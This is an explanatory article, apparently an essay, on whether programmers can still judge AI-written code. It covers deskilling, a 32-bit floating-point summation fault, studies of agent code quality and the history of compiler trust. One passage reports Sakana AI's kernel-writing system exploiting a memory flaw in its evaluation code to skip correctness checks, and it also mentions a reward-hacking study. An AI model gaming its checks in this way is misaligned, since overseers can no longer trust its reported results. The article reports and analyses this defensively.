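# Can expert programmers still judge the quality of code that AI writes for them?

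## What would it mean for an expert to lose the ability to judge code?

Code is the text that specifies what a computer should do. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of it. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the new code at several large technology companies, where programmers set the goals and check the results. Checking requires judgement, the ability to tell whether a piece of code is good. Some programmers now fear that they are losing that judgement. Many never had it for the underlying software that their own code depends on, because they had no reason to acquire it, and AI has begun to write that software too.

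### The layers under a sales report

An analyst at a chain of shops might want last year's sales by region. She trained in statistics and has programmed for fifteen years. She writes twenty lines of Python, a programming language, to read a file of receipts, group them by region, add up the amounts and print a table. Hardly any of the work happens in those lines. The grouping and adding happen in a data library, which is ready-made code that many other programs also use. The library depends on a language runtime, the program that carries out Python instructions and finds room in memory for the data. The runtime needs the operating system to fetch the file from the disk, and at the lowest level a processor adds binary numbers of a fixed width.

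At each of these boundaries, the programmer above relies on an abstraction, a component that she uses through a simpler description of what it does, without knowing how it does it. The interface is what users can rely on the component to do. The interface of the library's grouping function fits in one sentence: given a table and the name of a column, it returns one total for each value in that column. The implementation is the code that does this, and it is much longer. Whoever wrote it had to decide how to find the receipts that belong together, what to do when an amount is missing, and how many binary digits to reserve for a running total.

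The choice of digits belongs to low-level code, which deals directly with memory, number formats, timing or hardware. Most programmers never write any. The analyst is an expert in her own layer and a user of the layers beneath it. Programmers relied on lower layers in this way long before AI wrote code, trusting compilers to translate their programs into processor instructions.

Programmers have two everyday ways of checking a component, tests and code review. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. For example, receipts from Leeds for £2, £3 and £5 should give a total of £10. In code review, a second programmer inspects a proposed change, usually packaged as a "pull request", before it joins the shared code. A person can run a test without understanding the implementation, but review is of little use unless the reviewer understands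 it.

Coding agents have changed what programmers review. A chatbot returns a passage of code for the programmer to copy into place. Agentic tools, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues define them in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, accept a whole task of many steps and can inspect files, run commands and edit files. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the programmer states a task in ordinary language and the agent reads the project's code, writes or alters files, runs the tests, and repeats until it finishes or needs help. The change a person reviews has therefore often passed the project's tests already. Any fault (a defect in the code) that remains in such a change did not cause a failure (wrong behaviour when the code runs) in those tests, so the reviewer is left with the faults that are harder to catch.

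How much of the code the person then reads varies widely. Michels and colleagues use a distinction from the programmer Simon Willison, who says the AI served as a typing assistant if someone has reviewed, tested and understood all the code, however many of the lines it wrote. In "vibe coding", a name the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, the developer runs the program to see whether it works but does not read the code. The most extreme case in Michels and colleagues' review is a developer, Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents on a single project without reading what they produced. Few people work like that, though Johnston and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

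### Four kinds of quality

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "good" to describe code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. "Works" covers correctness (the code does what it should on every input its interface allows), security (nobody can use the code to do what its owner forbids) and speed. Ease of later change is the fourth quality. A component can have any of these qualities without the others, and they differ in how much of them a user can observe through the interface alone.

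Speed is the easiest quality for the analyst to see because she can time her report, but the result holds only for the data she tried. Suppose the library found matching receipts by comparing every pair. A thousand receipts would take about half a million comparisons, and a million receipts would take about half a trillion. A trial on the small file would finish at once, so she wouldn't learn from it that the large file would be slow.

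She can only partly tell from the output whether the program is correct. She can check the Leeds total if she already knows it or can work it out some other way. But she runs the program for the whole country because she doesn't know the answer, and a wrong total looks much like a right one. Even where she can check, she can check only the inputs she has, and the program is also supposed to work on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

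Security flaws are even harder to notice, because ordinary use rarely exposes them. A library with a vulnerability can still add up ordinary receipts correctly. An outsider can attack the component deliberately, as professional security testers do, but a failed attack shows only that the component resists that particular attack.

Using a component through its interface does not reveal how easy its code will be to change. Two implementations can return the same answers at the same speed even if one is clear and the other is so tangled that programmers are afraid to change it. The difference becomes apparent over months, in how long each change takes and how often it breaks something else. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to read the code.

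The companies' evidence about their own code follows this division. To support its claim that Claude's code works, Anthropic cites its staff's behaviour. Over a year, they corrected Claude, redirected it or took over from it less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Better code would produce that trend, but in principle so would staff noticing fewer problems, and the rate of correction alone cannot distinguish the two. On how easy the code is to change, Anthropic reports its engineers' opinions. Many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though they did not all agree. Google has offered a count of errors. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, the teams behind Chrome, Ads and Search used the company's Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. That is a substantial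 improvement if it holds up, but the count can include only errors that a person or tool detected.

### How much code AI writes

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with human developers reviewing it afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In late October, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gave a newer figure for its own code in the safety report it issued with Gemini 4 Argon that month. AI's share of the laboratory's production code is above 75%, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT.

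In the same DeepMind report, the share of pull requests that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. AI wrote most of the lines, but at DeepMind at least, people still contributed to about 88% of changes, and a person checked every change before release. These figures temper the picture in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company's way of working that spring "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents.

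Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the share of the company's code that Claude writes at "90%-plus", as reported by Thubron in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*. Anthropic's own count for May 2026 is more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figures differ mostly because the higher one includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude, and its tracing is incomplete. Some engineers there have stopped writing code altogether. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, as saying that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

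OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

Figures from other companies vary widely. Thubron lists 20% to 30% for Microsoft, more than 65% of new code at Snap, and a rise from 29% to 84% in four months at the financial company Chime. He warns that some firms count new code, others shipped code, and others anything AI helped with. EconoTimes points out that nobody has measured the whole industry. The closest substitute is a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that, on average, AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

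By Willison's test, a company could generate all its code with AI and still understand every line, so these percentages don't show how much code nobody understands. Finding out how closely people read the code they approve would take workplace surveys. But the volume of code does make close reading harder. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic rightly cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. An engineer who spent the same hours reading as before would have an eighth of the time for each line. Engineers who no longer type code have some extra time to read it, but Anthropic says human review has still become a bottleneck.

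### Familiarity, competence and three people who cannot judge

Competence is the general ability to judge code of a certain kind, whoever wrote it. It differs from familiarity, which is knowledge of one particular piece of software, gained by writing or studying it. An engineer quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The engineer has clearly lost familiarity with some particular software, but might be as good a judge of code as ever.

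The analyst's data library shows that someone can be competent to judge code without being familiar with it, or familiar with it without being competent to judge it. A programmer with long experience of low-level code who has never opened the library could say, after some days of reading, whether it handles memory safely and uses sensible number formats. The analyst has used the library every week for years and knows its interface by heart, but she could read the implementation for the same number of days and still be unable to tell careful memory handling from reckless. Reading restores familiarity, but it helps much less when the reader lacks the competence to make sense of the code.

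Now suppose an agent rewrites the grouping function, introduces a fault, and the change lands in front of three different people.

The analyst herself might be one of them. She never had the competence that this code demands, and nobody thought less of her for it. A newcomer who has directed agents since his first week at work could also lack that competence, because the tool did the work he would have learned from. This failure to acquire skill worries some of the programmers whose complaints appear in Sims's *Forced to vibe code at work, programmers say their skills are deteriorating*. They expect experienced colleagues to adapt, but fear for the generation after them.

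Another reviewer wrote low-level code for ten years, then spent several more telling agents what to build. He would once have spotted the fault but now misses it. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and it is strictly the only one of the three cases in which an expert *loses* the ability to judge. The developers who spoke to 404 Media for *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* believe it is happening to them. Sims reports that one programmer compared it to how people stopped memorising phone numbers once they had mobile phones. These accounts, most of them anonymous, describe how people feel. They show that the fear is real and common enough for a reporter to find, but they do not measure how much ability anyone has lost.

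The last reviewer is fully competent but has no time. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day reading Cherny's 27 pull requests would have under eighteen minutes for each. That might be enough for a one-line correction but far too little for a new grouping function. A designer at a mid-sized technology company told 404 Media that there is "no way to evaluate" changes on the scale the company asks for, especially with hundreds of colleagues producing more of them. This complaint is about quantity, but a designer may also lack the background to judge some of that code at any pace. People often fit more than one of these descriptions, and someone who can judge one layer of a program well may be unable to judge the next.

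All three reviewers find nothing wrong and approve the change, so a manager who looked only at the approvals could not tell them apart. If each had two free weeks, the hurried reviewer would find the fault, and the lapsed one might find it after some relearning. The analyst still would not know where to look. She would need years of different training, or someone else to review the code.

### The worry in five premises

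Programmers who fear a loss of judgement seldom set the argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Telling good code from bad takes competence in code of that kind.
2. People gain this competence by writing such code, and keep it up by continuing to write it.
3. When AI writes the code, people no longer get that practice.
4. Faults that a competent reader would have caught then go unseen.
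5. No other check, whether tests, an AI reviewer, a mathematical proof or another person's reading, makes up for the missing judgement.

If all five premises are true, experts will come to rely on software whose quality they cannot assess, and they will accept worse software. The argument depends on every premise. Someone who thinks people can learn to judge code by reading and repairing it will reject the second, while someone content to let machines check machines can accept the first four and reject the fifth.

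The premises also fit some people better than others. They describe the lapsed programmer exactly, and the newcomer nearly as well. The hurried reviewer can miss the fault even if the second and third premises are false, simply because there is more code than time to read it. The premises fit the analyst poorly, because she never practised low-level coding and so AI has not taken that practice away. She could not judge her data library when people wrote it either, but she trusted it because somebody else could. Whether the argument applies to her therefore depends on whether those other people stay competent and still read the code.

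## How can a fault stay invisible to an expert who uses the code every day?

Someone can check software thoroughly and still miss a fault that is invisible to her checks, meaning that every check gives the same verdict on the faulty code as it would on correct code for the same job. A test that both versions pass doesn't help her find the fault. Neither does a reviewer who would approve both, or one so wary of unfamiliar code that he would reject both.

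Whether a fault is invisible depends on the person as well as the code. Reading is also a check, and two readers can judge the same line differently. The only checks that count are those a person has some reason to make. A programmer might need less than a minute to type the one test that would expose a fault, but she will never run it if nothing she knows suggests it.

### A running total that stops

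Suppose a statistician has 20 million records, one for each parcel a company delivered last year, with a 1 for every parcel that arrived on time and a 0 for every late one. The average of the records is the share that arrived on time. The true share is 90%, though she doesn't know that yet. Her usual tools are slow, so she asks an AI model for a fast routine, and it writes a few lines of C code. The routine adds the records one by one, keeping the running total in a 32-bit floating-point number, then divides by the number of records. It reports an average of 0.839.

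A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the size. With only three digits, a counter can go from 998 to 999 to 1000, which is 1.00 × 10³. The next number, 1001, needs four digits. Rounding it to three gives 1.00 × 10³ again, so the counter stays at 1000 no matter how many times 1 is added.

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so a count of records stored in one stops rising at 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. The format can hold every whole number up to that point exactly, but just above it, the numbers it can hold are 2 apart. Adding 1 should give 16,777,217, which is halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The standard rule for ties rounds to the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is 0, which is 16,777,216, so the total stays the same for this record and every later one.

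Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026), in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, call this total stagnation. They measure how many digits of the smaller number take part in an addition as *u* = max(0, *p* − *d*), where *p* is the number of digits the format keeps and *d* is the difference between the two exponents. When the statistician's total is near a million, its exponent is 19 and the exponent of 1 is 0, so *u* is 24 − 19 = 5. That is enough, because 1 has only one significant digit. When the total reaches 2²⁴, *u* is 24 − 24 = 0 and the next record is not counted.

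The file contains 18 million ones, so the last 1,222,784 of them have no effect. Dividing 16,777,216 by 20 million gives 0.839. With the same 90% share, files of other sizes would give these results:

| Records | Ones in the file | Final running total | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0.900 |
| 18,000,000 | 16,200,000 | 16,200,000 | 0.900 |
| 19,000,000 | 17,100,000 | 16,777,216 | 0.883 |
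| 20,000,000 | 18,000,000 | 16,777,216 | 0.839 |
| 40,000,000 | 36,000,000 | 16,777,216 | 0.419 |

Before using the routine, the statistician tests it on a million records from an earlier year, for which she already knows the share. Its answer is exactly right because the total never comes near the limit. A thousand more tests of that size would also pass. If her daily files were small, using the routine every day wouldn't reveal the fault either, and each correct answer would give her more reason to trust the routine.

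The result also looks right, because 84% is a believable share of punctual deliveries. She would recheck the code if the routine reported an average above 1, or the 42% it gives for 40 million records. The routine doesn't crash or give a warning, and a second run gives exactly the same figure. If her file grew month by month past 18.6 million records, the reported share would fall from 90% to 88% and then to 84%, and she might start looking for the cause in the weather or the drivers. She was trained to worry about biased samples, missing records and chance, but none of these caused the error. A random sample of the same records would have given her about 90%, but statisticians usually take samples because a full count is impractical, and she already has one.

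She could also read the routine. It follows the steps she would take by hand, but the fault is in a single word, `float`, which sets the type of the total. In C, `float` means a 32-bit number, while in Python, the language she knows, it means a 64-bit number, which can hold every whole number up to about 9 quadrillion. Changing `float` to `double`, C's name for the 64-bit type, would make the routine correct. She could miss this fault without automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's work too little. She did check, and all her checks would have given the same results for the correct routine.

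A low-level programmer would notice that word early and ask how large the total could get. He would see why the model might have chosen it, since she had asked for speed and 32-bit numbers take half the memory of 64-bit ones. But he would wonder why a routine that only counts ones doesn't use an integer, since even a 32-bit integer can count past two billion. If he saw the total before the division, he might spot the fault without reading the code, because many low-level programmers know 16,777,216 by sight. He would also know several repairs. Mikaitis and Woolfenden list a wider format; compensated summation, which works out each rounding error and feeds it into later additions; and reordering the sum so that each addition combines numbers of similar size.

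### The same trap in real software

The parcels are invented, but the same problem has occurred with real data. In 2009 someone averaged 7.9 million measurements with two standard Python routines and got 90.3 from one and 93.6 from the other. Virtanen (2009), in *difference between different mean()s*, explained that the first routine kept its total in 32 bits and the second in 64, and called the problem "sort of a trap for the unwary". The 32-bit total in this case didn't stop growing completely, but by the end it was around 700 million, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 64 apart, so a measurement of about 94 could change it only by a multiple of 64. An average of 90.3 is as believable as 93.6, and the discrepancy was noticed because there were two results to compare.

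The first routine belonged to NumPy, the library that much of scientific Python depends on. Five years later, RayS (2014), in *numpy.mean still broken for largefloat32arrays*, reported the same weakness in every function the group had tried that kept a 32-bit total, whether or not the documentation mentioned it. They tested an array of 2²⁵ ones, whose average should be 1. A total that stops at 2²⁴ gives 0.5. According to a reply in the same thread, version 1.9 of NumPy adds numbers in short blocks and then combines the block totals, which keeps the numbers in each addition closer in size. NumPy's manual still warns that 32-bit averages can be inaccurate. Because such warnings are public, a good coding model may well choose a 64-bit total without being asked, but the statistician has no way of telling whether it did.

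Faults that produce believable wrong answers are much older than AI-written code. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to look for methodological mistakes in scientific Python, such as letting test data influence the training of a model. In one published project, the tool found that the program accepted a setting meant to fix the random numbers, so that others could repeat the experiment, but ignored it when splitting the data. Of 32 papers with code that the tool could examine, 24 had at least one fault that a second, stronger model confirmed. That figure is rough, because the second model upheld only 62% of the tool's reports and no person checked them. Samsonau collected the papers before July 2025, so most of the code probably predates coding agents.

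AI-written code also has faults of this sort. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and found that functional errors, where a program does the wrong thing, were among the most frequently reported. They also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who thought most errors in generated code were easy to identify, except for misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and missed edge cases. The 32-bit total belongs with these exceptions because it assumes that no file will contain more than 16.8 million ones.

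### A flaw in the scoring

People who work on low-level code can also miss faults if they trust a flawed automatic check. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. It took operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, had language models write faster versions, and kept the ones that scored best. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals.

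The scoring was supposed to confirm that each kernel gave the right answer before its speed counted. Import AI (2025) recounts that an outside reader examined some of the kernels and found that this check sometimes failed. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In another part of the statement, which appears in Bizety's *Cool Startup*, the company thanked the reader, who posts as @main_horse, and said that it had since changed the evaluation. The original scoring could not detect the faults in those kernels, because a kernel that skipped the work could pass just as a correct one did, but a competent outsider found them by testing the kernels independently.

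Developers of such systems now design their checks on the expectation that generated kernels will exploit weak scoring. Wafer, a company that evaluates AI-written kernels, runs each kernel repeatedly on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This caught a kernel that used more of the processor's shared memory than it was allowed. It was reading whatever lay beyond the limit, so its output changed between runs. Wafer also clears cached memory between timing runs, so that leftover data is less likely to hide the problem. The statistician's routine would pass the repeat test, since its total stops at the same number every time. Researchers can also withhold some tests from the system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of three leading models, compares the agents' scores on the tests they can optimise against with their results on real tasks withheld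 from them.

### Twelve ways to round a penny

A fault of design can be harder to detect than any of these, because the program's answers are all correct. Suppose a coding agent builds a company's financial reports over a year, one pull request at a time. It writes twelve report functions, for sales, refunds, commissions and so on, each with its own few lines for rounding amounts to the nearest penny. A better design would have one rounding function that all twelve reports use, but both designs give the same figure for every input. So no test of the reports' figures could expose this fault, unlike the statistician's, which she could have found if she had thought of the right test.

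The duplication becomes a problem when the rounding rule changes. The twelve functions round half a penny up, and the finance department now wants halves to go to the nearest even penny. A 5% commission on a £2.50 sale is 12.5p, which was 13p under the old rule and is 12p under the new one. A shared function would need only one edit, but somebody has to find and edit all twelve copies. The agent wrote them months apart, so one might multiply by 100 and add a half while another prints the amount as text with two decimal places. A programmer who had a 95% chance of finding each copy would find all twelve only about 54% of the time. If she missed one, its report would sometimes differ from the others by a penny, and it would still pass its old tests, which were written for the old rule.

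A reviewer can spot this fault without knowing about memory or number formats, but does need to know that the project already has rounding code somewhere else. A pull request shows mainly the lines that change, so each of the twelve requests could look reasonable by itself to a competent reviewer who didn't know the rest of the project. Separate copies also aren't always a mistake. If tax law governs one report and company policy another, their rules may need to change independently. The reviewer has to know what the reports are for to judge whether they should share the same code.

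Coding agents do make copies of this kind. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of five programming tasks, each building on the code from the one before. They counted a chain as duplicated once an agent had rewritten most of the logic of an existing function instead of using it. On average, 13.8% of chains were duplicated after the first task and 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed hardly changed. This increase shows that copies accumulate, but it doesn't by itself show that agents get worse, because a chain stays in the count once it is duplicated, and a steady 13.8% risk at each task would produce about 52% by the fifth.

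Other results in the study do point to a decline. The agents looked at nearly all of their own earlier functions before each task, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% at the second task to 69.1% at the fifth. In another trial with one model, giving it a short list of the existing functions and what they did raised reuse from 30% to 68%, while giving it the complete source code made no difference. Part of this gap may be because only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions.

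### What happens to whole projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known study of AI's effect on design quality in real projects. It examined 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history, and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that never adopted it. They used the matched projects, and adopters that hadn't started yet, to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, then compared the estimate with what happened.

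Adopters of an AI coding tool added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30% and stayed high. Cognitive complexity, a score that goes up with the branches and nesting a reader has to follow, rose by 42%.

Much of this came from the volume of code, because more code brings more warnings. When the researchers allowed for the projects' growth in a second analysis, the effect on warnings vanished, but complexity was still about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. That smaller figure is the better estimate of how much harder the code itself was to follow. Duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be chance. But SonarQube usually counts a passage as duplicated only if it has at least ten statements or 100 small units of code, so it wouldn't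 count twelve short rounding rules.

In a follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), used similar methods to study 518 projects that had accepted work from autonomous agents. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, and again there was no clear effect on duplication. In some of these projects, complexity was already above the estimate two months before the first agent's pull request, so the agents may not be responsible for the whole increase.

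The rise in complexity also differed between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and looked for files containing a team's written instructions for its AI tools, such as coding standards. Among projects that started with agents and had no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. These files can include a standing instruction to use the shared rounding function. But teams that write instructions may be more careful in general, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the files from the effect of that care.

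### Is the code harder to change?

Warnings and complexity scores matter only if they predict trouble for whoever works on the code next. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. In the second, the researchers gave these solutions at random to new participants, who had to extend them without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality.

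This experiment is the best evidence that AI assistance doesn't have to make code harder for people to change. However, it took place in late 2024, before agents were common, so a developer had worked on each solution alongside the assistant. Each solution also went through only one further change, so twelve copies of a rounding rule would not have had time to accumulate.

Experiments with agents cover more steps of automated work, though an agent rather than a human inherits the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from real projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only the versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. Agents then attempted a follow-on task, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. They did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task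 set, by up to 13.1 percentage points. On average, the drop was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The human versions may have had an advantage because the follow-on tasks came from those projects' own histories.

Standard measures of the code, including complexity scores, mostly couldn't explain the difference. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted trouble better. This weakens the case for using a rise in complexity, like the one in the Cursor projects, to measure how hard the code will be to change.

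Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the design of agent-written code. They took sequences of three changes from 50 projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code, mostly because of ordinary faults. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests from earlier steps, which the agents had never seen. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, agents did at least about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

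The two studies have conflicting results on whether agent code that passes its tests is still harder to build on. Pan and colleagues have the larger paired comparison, and their result rules out all but a very small disadvantage under the conditions they tested. But the typical project had only about 1,700 lines, the typical change affected only 17 of them, and the study tested only three changes in a row. Their finding is good evidence against a hidden disadvantage in small, short projects, but weaker evidence about a system that agents have extended for a year.

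Code quality seems to suffer more over longer sequences of changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by having them build programs from scratch and extend them through three to eight rounds of new requirements. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the complexity ended up in functions that were already complex, and in about three-quarters, the share of redundant code grew. The agents' code was about twice as bad on both measures as that of 473 open-source Python projects. Asking for clean code made the first version better but didn't slow the decline. The models tested are all older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, and the newer ones among them weren't consistently better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had much less concentrated complexity than GPT-5.2 Codex, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had slightly more than Opus 4.5.

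Poor design made extra work for AI agents in one small test, though it didn't stop them from finishing tasks. Some people argue that the rules of good design will soon stop mattering much, because they exist for human readers and agents are taking over the work. An agent could make all twelve rounding edits in a few minutes. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) tested agents on 33 tasks in six pairs of codebases that differed in how clean they were. Agents finished as many tasks in the messy code as in the clean code, which supports the argument. But in the clean code they went back to files they had already edited about a third less often.

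## Have programmers not always relied on code they cannot judge?

Hardly any programmers read the machine code that a compiler produces, and few could judge it. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, the only people who can still think about machine code are those who build compilers, language runtimes and chips, and those who write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Everyone else has given up that ability or never had it, and hardly anyone regards this as a crisis.

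This is the best argument for seeing AI as one more move to a higher level of work. Most of the premises behind the worry also held for compilers. Compilers took over writing machine code, programmers stopped practising it, and most could no longer spot a fault in it. But they went on building useful software, so something must have made up for the missing judgement, contrary to the fifth premise. The argument applies to AI only if the same substitute exists for AI-written code, or if people can build it.

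### How programmers came to accept compiled code

Before 1954 nearly all programmers wrote machine instructions themselves or used assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that they had a low opinion of "automatic programming" when his team at IBM began work on the FORTRAN compiler, mainly because of speed. Earlier systems had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, and enthusiasts had oversold them. When Backus and two colleagues toured the country to explain their plans to customers, most listeners didn't believe that compiled programs would be efficient. The team thought customers might well reject the whole system if a compiled program ran only half as fast as a hand-written one.

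The compiler therefore rearranged programs heavily to save time, and by 1956 its output was surprising the people who built it. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 conference talk, Backus said the team would think a piece of compiled code was wrong, study it carefully and finally realise it was correct. The same loop could produce no instructions in one place and many scattered instructions in another. Even these experts couldn't judge the output at a glance, but they knew machine code well enough to tell, with some study, whether it was right.

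IBM sent the compiler to customers in April 1957 with many faults. Users reported them by telegram, letter and telephone, and Hal Stern, a member of the team, sent correction cards to every installation. Each site also received a complete listing of the compiler, a volume four or five inches thick that people called the "Tome". So the first users could read the compiler's code, and many had the training to understand it.

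Programmers soon had less reason to check the instructions a compiler produced. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions. The program's output was wrong, but he traced the mistake to one of his own statements without examining the instructions or the contents of memory. He guessed that writing the program by hand might have taken three days, plus the time to debug it. The team chose this example and admitted that a single case is seldom a good measure. Still, it shows why people stopped looking at the compiled instructions, since the FORTRAN statements were enough to explain what had gone wrong.

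A year later, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reported a survey of 26 sites with an IBM 704, the computer FORTRAN was made for. More than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. According to one contractor's records, each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much as one written by hand, and users found that the programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from the 1978 conference, a manager who had been sceptical at the time asked why such a hostile audience changed its mind so quickly. Backus thought the reason was mainly economic.

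Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, sees the same pattern in today's arguments about AI. The resemblance is real, but the sceptics of 1957 had an advantage over the analyst with her sales report. They mainly doubted the speed of compiled code, which anyone can measure without reading the code, and they could write the same program by hand and compare the two. They also adopted FORTRAN because it saved money, before anyone had built most of the safeguards that now justify trusting a compiler. The rapid spread of AI coding tools is therefore weak evidence that their output deserves trust, and the tools' present faults are an equally weak guide to whether it ever will.

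### What the trust rests on now

Early compilers were less reliable than modern ones, and their quirks varied by manufacturer. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, recalls that programmers still debugged in assembly language as a last resort. People wrote standards, which define what each construct in a language must do, so that the same program could run on different computers. If two programmers disagree about whether a compiler is wrong, they can usually settle it from the standard, without asking what the program's author intended.

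Compilers are also repeatable. The same version with the same settings turns the same source code into the same instructions, so the compiler's developers can reproduce a failure that a user reports. Once they fix it, everyone who updates the compiler gets the fix.

The number of users matters because a rare fault may only become noticeable after many uses. Suppose a fault causes a noticeable failure once in 100,000 uses. If people run the program a million times a day, they will see about ten failures a day, but a company that runs it ten times a day will see one about every 27 years. *Toward understanding compiler bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Zhang and Su, 2016) examined about 50,000 bugs and 30,000 repairs from more than a decade of work on two widely used compilers. A private program with one user would never accumulate a record like that.

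Even so, ordinary use does not expose every compiler fault. Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. Each program has only one correct answer, so if one compiler's version disagrees with the rest, that compiler is probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, supplied with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. A programmer could not have found that fault by reading the source, because the source was correct.

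These results show that people had trusted compilers more than the evidence justified, but they also helped to make that trust more reasonable. Developers repaired most of the faults that the group reported in GCC and LLVM. Across the versions tested, the share of random programs that crashed each compiler fell at least a thousandfold. Part of that fall came from repairing the faults Csmith had found, so it is weaker evidence about programs that people write.

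CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, did best in these tests. It has a machine-checked mathematical proof that its central stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six wrong translations in the opening stage, which the proof didn't cover at that time. It also exposed a gap in CompCert's description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. But the group found no faults in the stages of CompCert that optimise the program, though they found some in those stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had turned up no wrong translations by the version then in development. Most programmers can't be relying on proof, though, because very few people use verified compilers, as Eline (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*.

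Aviation has explicit rules for when engineers may skip reading generated code. Engineers often design flight software as diagrams, which a code generator turns into C. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, they must verify that C as if a person had written it, unless they can show that the generator is qualified. A generator's maker qualifies it by specifying exactly what it must do and testing it against those requirements. For the most critical flight software, this is about as demanding as the work on the software itself. The approval covers only a particular version used in a particular way, and a changed version needs a new assessment. Makers of a general coding model would struggle to meet such a rule because they would first have to specify the correct output for any request in English.

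### Where the lower layers show through

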